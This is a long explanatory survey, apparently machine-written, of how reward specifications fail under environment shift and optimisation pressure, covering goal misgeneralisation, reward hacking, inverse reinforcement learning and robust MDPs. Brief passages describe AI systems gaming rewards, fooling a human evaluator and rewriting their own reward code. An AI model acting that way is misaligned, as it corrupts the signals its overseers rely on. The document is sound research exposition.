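# Reward specifications that fail when the environment changes or adversaries act

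## What a reward specification is and how it can fail

A reward specification is the objective that designers give an automated system to optimise. It may be a formula that awards points for some events and deducts them for others, a model that predicts human approval, or a set of rules and thresholds. The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not they wrote it down. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so it does what the designers want only to the extent that the specification matches the intended objective. The match tends to be closest in the conditions where the designers tested the system. The specification can fail later, when conditions change or when a person or a search process looks for cases where the two differ.

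### States, actions and points

The designers of a small robot that carries parcels along a town's pavements might give it 100 points for each delivery, subtract one point for every second it spends moving, and subtract 200 points for every collision that its bumper registers.

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (where the robot is, where the pedestrians are, whether the parcel is still on board) and a set of actions (turn, speed up, stop). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. A reward function attaches points to states and actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later, so that a point earned t steps from now counts for γ to the power t. A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probability.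 Training searches for a policy π with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor can change what the robot does even when the points stay the same. Suppose a delivery is 40 seconds away, with one step per second. At γ = 0.99, the 100 points for the delivery are worth about 67 at the outset and the running charge comes to about 33, so the trip is worth making. At γ = 0.9, the delivery is worth 1.5 points and the charge is nearly 10. A parked robot scores zero, so the best policy is never to leave the depot. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found the same sensitivity in a small simulated world: some reward functions that produced good behaviour at a discount factor of 0.8 produced poor behaviour at 0.99.

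A specification's operating regime is the range of conditions for which designers built and tested it. For the robot, this might be dry days on quiet streets. An environment shift is a change from those conditions in the situations the system encounters, the dynamics of its environment or the population of other agents.

### Why a proxy passes its tests

The robot's points are a proxy reward, which the system optimises in place of the intended objective. Designers use proxies because the intended objective is hard to measure or learn from. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe three kinds of error that can result. The weights may be wrong, for example if 200 points is too small a penalty for a collision. The proxy may capture the wrong concept, as when bumper contact stands in for harm. Or its scope may be too narrow, as it would be if the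 bumper covered only the front of the robot.

Designers mostly find such errors by training a policy on a reward, watching what it does, and adjusting the reward until they are satisfied. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues examined published rewards for self-driving cars and asked the authors how they had designed them. Authors replied for eight publications, and in every case they had used some version of this process.

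The weakness of the loop is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum. The reward for a whole trip ξ is then $r(\xi; w) = w^\top \phi(\xi)$, where φ counts the deliveries, seconds, collisions and so on, and w holds the points for each. If no possible trip in the test streets involves wet concrete, its count is always zero, and its weight could be 0 or −1,000 without changing what the robot does there. Similarly, when features always have the same value as each other, only the sum of their weights affects behaviour until their values differ. Watching more carefully on the same streets doesn't help, because the tests compare only the choices available there.

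Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that if two reward functions lead to similar behaviour in the training environment, the designer's choice of one is little evidence against the other. Their example is a robot that encounters lava when its designer had planned only for grass and dirt.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 practitioners a simple grid world in which a creature must drink before it can eat, and asked them to train the best agent they could. In 68% of cases, the practitioners overfitted the reward to their chosen algorithm or its settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy was significantly different from what they intended. They tended to judge each state and action separately, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Overfitting to a learning algorithm is different from overfitting to streets or weather, but the mechanism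 is the same, because a reward adjusted until it looks good in one set-up may not work in another.

Language models now run the loop too, writing candidate rewards as code, reading the training results and revising. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems and reports how high-scoring policies looked on video. On two tasks for a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 learned policies exceeded 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the authors also hand-scripted policies that hop facing backwards or rock in place, and the raters' taste can't easily explain why these earned comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more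 than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### Three failures that look alike

Someone who sees the delivery robot misbehave cannot tell from the pavement what has gone wrong. Consider three bad trips, leaving discounting aside.

The robot earns 60 points for going around a crowded market in 40 seconds and 70 points for cutting through it in 30. When it cuts through, it touches nobody, but people have to jump out of its way. The route that scores higher on the proxy is therefore worse by the intended objective.

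On another day the parcel is for number 3, but the robot drives smoothly past number 3 and stops at the last house in the street. Every recipient in training happened to live in the last house. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though the training reward was right.

On a third trip, glare from the low sun overwhelms the camera and the robot hits a lamp post. The robot's perception failed, but its reward and goal were both fine.

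One useful test of a reward is to check how it would score a bad outcome. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes a careful version, which compares the estimated return of an observed trip with that of the same trip changed as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour. If the trip with the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. The reward in the market trip example fails this test, as does the reward for a well-known robot arm that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *Specification gaming*. The designers wanted the arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

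If the reward function gives the bad outcome a low score, the reward is not at fault, and the type of failure depends on whether the agent was still competently pursuing some goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. By their formal criterion, goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and the behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of an unoptimised rule. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting; otherwise the failure is due to a lack of skill.

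One of their experiments shows both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot while its score fell further below zero, although the score was among its observations. Its skill at following made the result worse than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

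The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. A loophole needs a different reward, and more training on the old one may make the problem worse. For the misplaced coin, Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. Better sensors would fix the lamp post failure. A remedy applied to the wrong failure can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when a planner's reward is biased, a more accurate model of the world helps it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

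Perception errors and reward errors are harder to separate than the three trips suggest, because a robot often computes its reward from its own sensors, so a perception error can become a reward error. If the bumper misses a soft collision with a dog, the robot records no penalty, while the designers' formula applied to the facts deducts 200 points. Scoring the outcome both ways is useful because a difference between the two scores shows that the fault is in the measurement.

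Usage also varies. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, which would make the coin example a specification failure. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar view, attributing goal misgeneralisation to specifications that leave several goals open. It separately classifies harm caused by missing context, such as when a system tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. Failures can also combine. The same paper cites an experiment in which AI systems were trained in settings that allowed minor gaming, such as flattery, and occasionally went on to alter the code of their own reward function.

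### Three sources of adversarial pressure

Adversarial pressure is a deliberate or automatic search for situations in which a specification or a policy does badly. It can expose within hours a fault that years of ordinary drift would not, because ordinary changes, such as changes in the weather, occur without regard to the specification's faults.

Another agent in the environment may do the searching. Schoolchildren discover that the delivery robot halts whenever anyone stands within a metre of it, and they hold it at a crossing for fun. Other people's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities in the robot's MDP, so adversarial behaviour amounts to an environment shift chosen for its effect. The misleading bot among the coloured spheres was a mild case because it followed a fixed script and did not adapt to its victim.

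Tampering changes the reward signal itself. If a delivery counts once the recipient's phone confirms it, a fraudster can send false confirmations without changing anything on the streets. The system may also tamper with its own reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that every specification has some physical form, such as a function stored on a computer or a preference in somebody's head, and a system that acts in the real world may be able to alter it. The boundary between tampering and ordinary gaming is unclear. For example, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought the hand was grasping the object. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction somewhat imprecise.

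The remaining source of failure is the optimiser, which can cause failure without anyone intending harm. Training searches for high scores, and it can find them wherever the proxy gives too much reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower performance on the intended objective. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which researchers trace to a 1975 work by Goodhart and usually quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

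Skalse and colleagues made the idea precise by calling two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. If the robot can choose at random, this proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. They proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them gives all policies the same value or both rank all policies in the same order.

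By that standard nearly every proxy is suspect, so the definition is little help in predicting which ones will cause trouble in practice. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more workable one. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy and true reward to correlate over the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

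This way of putting it also shows how an optimiser produces an environment shift of its own. Up to a constant, the return of a policy equals

$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),$$

where the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Designers check the proxy under the occupancy measure of some early or familiar policy. Training changes the policy, the occupancy measure moves with it, and it moves towards whatever pays best. The transition probabilities can stay exactly as they were. The system still ends up in situations where nobody compared the proxy with the intended objective.

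In a traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, the designers wanted short commutes and used average speed as the proxy. The two go together under normal human driving. Small neural networks controlling a car on a slip road learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road permanently. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for it, so average speed rose, but the average commute also became longer because the stopped car never arrived. Of the nine proxies they tested across four environments, five led to lower true reward as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at some threshold. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in language models, where strong optimisation pushes outputs into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered.

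Sometimes the optimiser itself changes the environment. Shah and colleagues had an agent learn to fell trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at felling always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared most of its plots and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. The agent's own felling caused the shift that exposed the failure, but the reward was correct throughout, so they class it as goal misgeneralisation.

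### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof covers only the cases that meet its assumptions. Models that plan for the worst case can show how much performance is lost to caution, provided the actual change is one the modeller allowed for. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the intended objective exactly and can alter one condition at a time, but the environment is artificial. If a trained opponent beats a policy, the policy certainly has a weakness, but a better opponent might still succeed where one has failed. Experiments on learned rewards for language models study widely used systems, though researchers have to estimate the intended objective from human or machine judgments. An audit of a published driving reward shows how the formula ranks a crash against a safe trip, but doesn't establish how a car would drive. Accident investigations and the record of a robotaxi fleet's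 failures come from real streets, but outsiders seldom see the objective those vehicles were optimising, so they often have to infer which kind of failure occurred.

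## Proofs about moving a reward to a changed environment

A reward can stop producing the intended behaviour when one probability in the environment changes, even if the states, the actions and what the designers want stay the same. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example small enough to solve by hand.

### A penalty that depends on the floor

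A robot has two routes to a goal. On the bumping route, it knocks against a table for one step and then reaches the goal. On the slippery route, it reaches the goal without touching anything unless it slips, which happens with probability p and leaves it stuck against a wall forever. The designers want to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without touching anything. That probability is zero on the bumping route and 1 − p on the slippery one, so the robot should take the slippery route whenever p is below 1.

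Suppose the designers give 1 point for the goal and subtract r points for each step spent touching something. On the bumping route the robot loses r at once and collects the goal one step later, so the route is worth −r + γ. On the slippery route it collects γ with probability 1 − p. If it slips, it loses r on every step from then on, which adds up to r/(1 − γ) after discounting. The slippery route is therefore worth

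$$(1-p)\gamma - \frac{pr}{1-\gamma}.$$

Setting this above −r + γ and rearranging, the robot makes the intended choice only if

$$r > \frac{p\gamma}{1 - p/(1-\gamma)},$$

provided that p is smaller than 1 − γ.

With γ = 0.8 and a slip probability p of 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. The minimum rises to 0.48 at p = 0.15 and 3.04 at p = 0.19. The denominator reaches zero at p = 0.2, and no penalty works at that probability or higher. The robot on the slippery route then expects to spend at least as much discounted time against the wall as it would spend against the table on the bumping route, so a bigger penalty lowers the value of the slippery route at least as much. Littman and colleagues point out that at p = 0.3 the inequality holds only if r is below −0.48, which means rewarding the robot for bumping into things.

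Designers have to choose the penalty before they know which floors the robot will meet. If they test at p = 0.1 and choose a penalty of 0.2 to leave a little margin, the reward fails once p passes 1/9 (about 0.11). The best policy is then to hit the table on purpose, even though the floor is only slightly wetter than the one in the laboratory. A penalty of 10 would work until p is about 0.197. For a more far-sighted robot with γ = 0.99, no penalty works once the slip probability reaches 1%.

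Littman and colleagues concede that the example is a bit contrived, though they report seeing the same thing in large and natural state spaces.

### A reward with a memory

The example fails because a discounted sum counts the expected number of steps in bad states, whereas the designers care only whether there were any. One bit of memory, recording whether the robot has touched something yet, mostly fixes this. If the robot pays the penalty r only on first contact, the slippery route is worth (1 − p)γ − pr and is the better choice when r is greater than pγ/(1 − p). For every p below 1, some penalty now works. At p = 0.3, any penalty above 0.35 works.

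The right penalty still depends on p. To remove that dependence, the designers have to count the first contact as failure of the whole task, so that the robot gets no reward for reaching the goal afterwards. The bumping route then never succeeds and the slippery route succeeds with probability 1 − p, which is the comparison the designers intended.

Littman and colleagues write such tasks in a variant of linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Here the requirement is "no bad state until the goal", and the robot maximises the probability of satisfying it. A translation procedure turns the formula into extra states, which supply the memory.

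Ordinary temporal logic is too strict for a system that has to learn its transition probabilities from experience. For example, a system might be required to stay in a good state forever, and have one action that never leaves the state and another that leaves it once in a million steps. The first action satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, yet no fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish them reliably. In the variant, geometric linear temporal logic, a requirement expires with a constant probability at each step. If that probability is 0.1, the second action succeeds with a probability of about 0.99999, so mistaking it for the first barely reduces the chance of success.

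The expiry rate brings back a little of the earlier problem because, like a discount factor, it determines whether a long dry route is better than a short one with a small risk of slipping. The formula also covers only the bad states that someone thought to list.

### Changes that never matter

Some changes to a reward are safe in every environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy as it was. So does potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

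$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trip the additions cancel. Whatever the robot gains on entering a state it gives back, suitably discounted, on leaving, and all that remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every trip from the same start loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies cannot change. The transition probabilities never enter the argument. (If a trip stops after n steps, a remainder of γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, so designers set the potential to zero wherever a trip can end.)

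A reward that arrives only at the goal makes learning slow, so designers often use shaping to add hints along the way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to steer a bicycle received reward for moving closer to its goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances and never arrived. If the shaping reward had been based on a potential that rises towards the goal, the agent would have lost the reward it gained by approaching each time it moved away again.

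Scaling and shaping are almost the only changes with this guarantee. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that two rewards agree about every gamble between trips from the same start if and only if they differ by shaping and positive scaling. Agreement about every gamble is slightly more than a designer needs, since two rewards can differ in another way and still rank all policies identically under any transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate give an example of such a pair.

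### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

Many more changes to a reward are invisible in one particular environment but cause problems when the environment shifts. The theorems about them mostly concern inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from the behaviour of an agent, usually called the expert. Part of the method's appeal is that a reward should transfer to a new environment better than a copy of the behaviour would. If researchers could recover the reward that a driver in one city was optimising, they might use it to train a different car in another city.

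An algorithm of this kind must assume something about how behaviour depends on reward. The three common assumptions are that the expert always takes a best action, that it takes better actions with higher probability, and that it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Under all three, the reward for a transition affects behaviour only through its average over the possible next states. Moving reward from one possible outcome of an action to another therefore doesn't change the expert's behaviour, as long as the average stays the same.

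Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap round. During training the floor is slippery, and an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. Reward A gives 1 point for any rightward step, diagonal or not, and takes away 1 point for any leftward step. Reward B gives −1 for a step straight right and +2 for either rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward steps. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 point under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left averages −1 under both, and trying to go up or down averages zero. No amount of data from the slippery floor can therefore distinguish the two rewards. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, the agent maximises reward A by going right and reward B by going left.

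There is no guarantee that a small change in the environment will do only a little harm. Skalse and Abate (2023) presumed that it would in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they later proved otherwise. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour include pairs that are as far apart in the new environment as two rewards can be. The distance used here bounds how much one can lose by optimising the wrong reward.

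In the grid, if the chance of going straight rises by one percentage point, from 33.3% to 34.3%, reward B still averages 0.97 for an attempt to go right, almost the same as before. But the difference between the two rewards can be made arbitrarily large without affecting training. A reward of −133 for a step straight right and +68 for each rightward diagonal still averages exactly 1 on the training floor, but it averages −1.01 on the new floor, so the agent goes left.

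Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was designed for. For example, suppose an agent can go from a first state to a last one either directly or through a middle state, and shaping adds 900 points for entering the middle state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 the two adjustments cancel, since the loss arrives a step later and counts for 900. At γ = 0.89 the detour gains 10 points, which may outweigh all the other rewards. The theorem on discount factors requires only that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next.

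If the agent could reach every state in training, two rewards that had the same best policies from the old starting points still have the same best policies when the starting points change.

These ambiguities arise even though every transition occurred in training and only the frequencies changed, unlike the one in inverse reward design, where the lava had never appeared in training. Like the algorithms, designers who adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right can't rule out these alternatives, because they judge the reward by the same kind of evidence. However, they usually know why they chose their numbers, and the theorems leave that information out.

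### Two experts and the wrong reward

A reward like −133 for one outcome and +68 for its neighbours looks artificial. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two experts to learn from, where the misleading reward is as simple as the true one.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 point for each step in state 1. In the first expert's environment the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second expert's environment that probability is 0.25, except that one of the two actions in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. Both experts receive a bonus for randomness, and since their choices have little or no effect, they act almost at random.

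Suppose that the algorithm returns the negative of the true reward, −1 for each step in state 1. The first expert's behaviour is optimal under this reward, because the expert's actions make no difference. The second expert's behaviour falls short of optimal by an amount that shrinks to zero as β does. With a limited number of demonstrations and a small β, there would be no good reason to reject this reward.

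In the new environment choices do matter. In state 0 the agent can stay or cross to state 1, and from state 1 there is no way back. It starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. Leaving the randomness bonus aside, the right policy crosses at once and earns 9 points from state 0 or 10 from state 1, an average of 9.5. A policy trained on the negated reward sits in state 0 and earns nothing there, though it still gets 10 when it happens to start in state 1. Its average is 5, a loss of 4.5. With the bonus included, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81. (The formula in the paper puts the choice in state 1 instead. The reported figure fits the version given here, and without the bonus both versions lose 4.5.)

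### When several environments pin the reward down

The experts in that example reveal little because their environments leave much the same things undetermined. Experts in more varied environments can reveal much more.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly when two experts are enough. They assume that each expert maximises reward plus a randomness bonus of weight λ. For a single expert with policy π and transition probabilities T, pick any number v(s) you like for each state. Exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and gives the states those values:

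$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

One expert therefore leaves one free number per state. A second expert with the same reward but different transition probabilities gives another formula with its own free numbers. The two formulas must give the same reward for every state and action, which produces linear equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. If the matrix of those equations has rank 2|S| − 1, the reward is determined up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends. Rolland and colleagues proved that this rank condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

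Two experts in the same environment can also determine the reward if they discount the future differently and the available actions lead to sufficiently different states. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features also helps, because it leaves fewer unknown numbers, but it brings back the risk of leaving out a feature that matters later.

Sometimes no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. Suppose that some part of the state, such as the weather, is unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state. Adding any amount of reward that depends only on the weather will not change any expert's behavior. The added reward is harmless as long as the agent cannot control the weather. But if it depends on something like traffic density, which a single delivery robot cannot affect, it stops being harmless when the robot is replaced by a fleet of ten thousand that can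 change the traffic.

The rank condition has a practical weakness, because it is either true or false. The two-state example satisfies it for every β above zero, however tiny, and the negated reward still passes for nearly correct. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes that are invisible in it, and these sets are flat spaces, like planes. Two environments are informative to the extent that their planes tilt away from each other, and the relevant tilt θ is what mathematicians call the second principal angle. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward under any transition probabilities at all loses at most

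$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of the true reward, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the bound.

The constants in the bound can be enormous. For the usual randomness bonus, with γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than the weight of the bonus, one factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and no realistic set of demonstrations would make the guarantee useful. But the bound gives only a sufficient condition for the worst case, and the experimental results look much better. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from two experts on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and tested it in a south wind and in still air with the controls switched around. The reward transferred better when the experts' winds were stronger, which made their environments more different.

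They also show that a reward learned from a single expert in one environment transfers to nearby ones with an error that grows with the difference between the environments. This is compatible with the theorem that a change in a single state can make two indistinguishable rewards opposites, because the error bound includes the square of the largest distance between any two rewards under consideration, and Skalse and Abate put no limit on that distance. On the grid, fooling the agent after a change of one percentage point required rewards in the hundreds. Designers who know that no step can be worth more than 2 points either way can rule out that particular reward.

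These two results give some reason to collect demonstrations in deliberately varied conditions and to bound the reward. Both still require that the experts share one true reward and come close to maximising it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can relax the second requirement, but doing so adds an error term.

### Means treated as ends

The misleading rewards discussed so far came from inference. Marklund and colleagues study the mistake of rewarding a means as though it were an end, which people make when they write rewards by hand and algorithms make when they learn from people's choices.

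The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0 points. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches a state called the means, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to a state called the end, which is worth M points, after which it returns to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving on. The worst possible average is −1, from staying at the means forever.

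Suppose M = 20 and the proxy is correct except that it gives +1 at the means instead of −1. Whether this error does harm depends on ε. At ε = 1/15, moving on earns an average of about 1.24 under the proxy and staying at the means earns 1, so the agent moves on and earns a true average of 1.12. At ε = 1/20, moving on earns only 0.95 under the proxy, so the agent stays at the means and its true average is −1, although moving on would have earned 0.86. The agent's choice switches at ε = 1/19. The reward is the same in both cases, and the environment differs only in that reaching the means takes a little longer at ε = 1/20.

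The theorem in Marklund and colleagues covers a wider range of proxies. They measure how far a proxy leans from the true reward towards the value function, which credits each state with the rewards that will follow from it. If the proxy leans that way at all, the best policy under it earns the lowest possible average true reward once M is large enough and ε is small enough, because the agent can visit the end only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely.

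An ordinary way of learning rewards can produce proxies of this kind. An algorithm shows people two short clips of behaviour, asks which is better, and assumes that they judge only what happens in the clips. If people also consider what is likely to happen after each clip, the algorithm rewards states for what they are likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people judge this way and the clips are single steps from the same starting state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, staying at the means is then the best policy under the learned reward for any M above about 1.08.

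The result about clips holds in any MDP, but the proofs that such a proxy leads to the worst possible outcome cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. At least one practical example fits the pattern. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but one trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the reward model rewarded it for being close to the key.

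This also applies to shaping, because hints for learning are rewards for means too. Suppose the delivery robot gets a flat bonus of 5 points each time it arrives at a recipient's gate. While recipients answer the door, the bonus speeds up learning and does little harm. Then the town fits new locks and the robot can no longer get in. Reaching a gate is now useless but still earns the bonus, so the robot may earn the most reward by going from gate to gate all day.

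If the designers had put the same hint into a potential, the robot would have to give the bonus back on leaving the gate and, because of discounting, would lose a little by waiting there. Once it retrained or replanned under the new conditions, its best policy would be to stay at the depot, just as it would be with no hint. An out-of-date potential can still slow learning by steering the robot the wrong way at first, and it doesn't help a robot that keeps following its old policy. But it doesn't change which policy is best, whereas using the same out-of-date estimate of how promising each state is as a reward can change it.

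### How often a shift does damage

The proofs show that damaging shifts exist but do not estimate how common they are. Two of the examples suggest rather different frequencies.

On the slippery grid, a small shift reverses the agent's direction only if the learned reward has huge entries that nearly cancel. An algorithm biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose such a reward. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as a worst case and sketch a less pessimistic version. One would pick a set of rewards that very probably contains the true one, ensure that the algorithm also chooses from that set, and check whether any two members can fit the same behaviour and still disagree. The answer depends on which rewards people have in mind, which is hard to specify.

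Simplicity does not protect the reward in the case of the robot and the table. A penalty of 0.2 for touching things is about as simple as a reward can be, yet it fails when the slip probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12. Whether it fails depends on how close the penalty is to its threshold and how much floors vary. Someone could measure the variation in floors, but the distance to the threshold is harder to find, because the robot behaves perfectly right up to it and testing on the original floor shows only that the penalty is on the correct side.

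The theorems also assume an agent that finds the best policy for its reward. A weaker agent might never discover that hitting the table earns more reward, so the fault would stay hidden until somebody improved the training. Engineers who can't say how likely a bad shift is can instead plan for the worst one within a stated range, but they still have to choose that range, for example by deciding how wet the floor could get.

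## Planning for the worst case: robust decision models

A robust Markov decision process is a model for planning when nobody knows the transition probabilities or the rewards exactly. An ordinary MDP has one table of transition probabilities and one reward function. A robust MDP has a whole set of possible tables and reward functions, known as the uncertainty set, and the planner looks for the policy that earns the most if the worst member of the set turns out to be the true one. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the uncertainty set and P for a table of transition probabilities, the planner solves

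$$\max_\pi \min_{(P,R)\in\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a longer road. Crossing the bridge succeeds 95% of the time in a west wind and 75% of the time in an east wind, while the road succeeds 80% of the time in any weather. If the wind blows from the west four days in five, the bridge succeeds 91% of the time on average, so an ordinary planner takes it. A robust planner ignores how often each wind blows, compares the bridge's worst case of 75% with the road's 80%, and takes the road.

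*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) traces the approach to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern form dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar published *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui published *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Nilim and El Ghaoui started from the practical problem that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly.

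Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to build the set from data. Their method uses a record of past transitions to construct a set that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95%. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. With at least 95% confidence, the policy will perform at least that well.

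### One state at a time

Planners usually solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards, computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The same trick works for a robust MDP if the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that it consists of a separate set for each state, and any choice from one can go with any choice from another. The value of a state then satisfies

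$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{(P_s,R_s)\in\,\mathcal{U}_s}\ \sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[R_s(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_s(s'|a)\,v(s')\Big],$$

where $\pi_s(a)$ is the probability of taking action a in state s. A planner can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly, and the error shrinks by a factor of at least γ each time.

Researchers often describe the minimisation as the move of an opponent called nature, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) do when they compare robust MDPs to zero-sum games. This opponent exists only in the calculation, unlike the trained opponents that some researchers set against finished policies. The textbook *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that rectangularity makes nature's options closely resemble the planner's. The planner picks a mix of actions in each state and nature picks a row of probabilities in each state, so neither has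 to coordinate choices across states. As a result, the planner can find a best policy that depends only on the present state.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) note in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that without such structure the problem can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Rectangularity makes the planner too cautious. Suppose that the robot's route now has two bridges facing opposite ways. On the first, the robot succeeds with probability 0.95 in a west wind and 0.75 in an east wind, and on the second these probabilities are reversed. The wind doesn't change during a trip, so the robot crosses both with probability 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, whichever way it blows. But a rectangular set allows the wind to differ between bridges. The worst case then has an east wind on the first and a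 west wind on the second, and the planner calculates a success probability of only 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If there is also a tunnel that works with probability 0.65, the planner will choose it, although the bridges are better in either wind.

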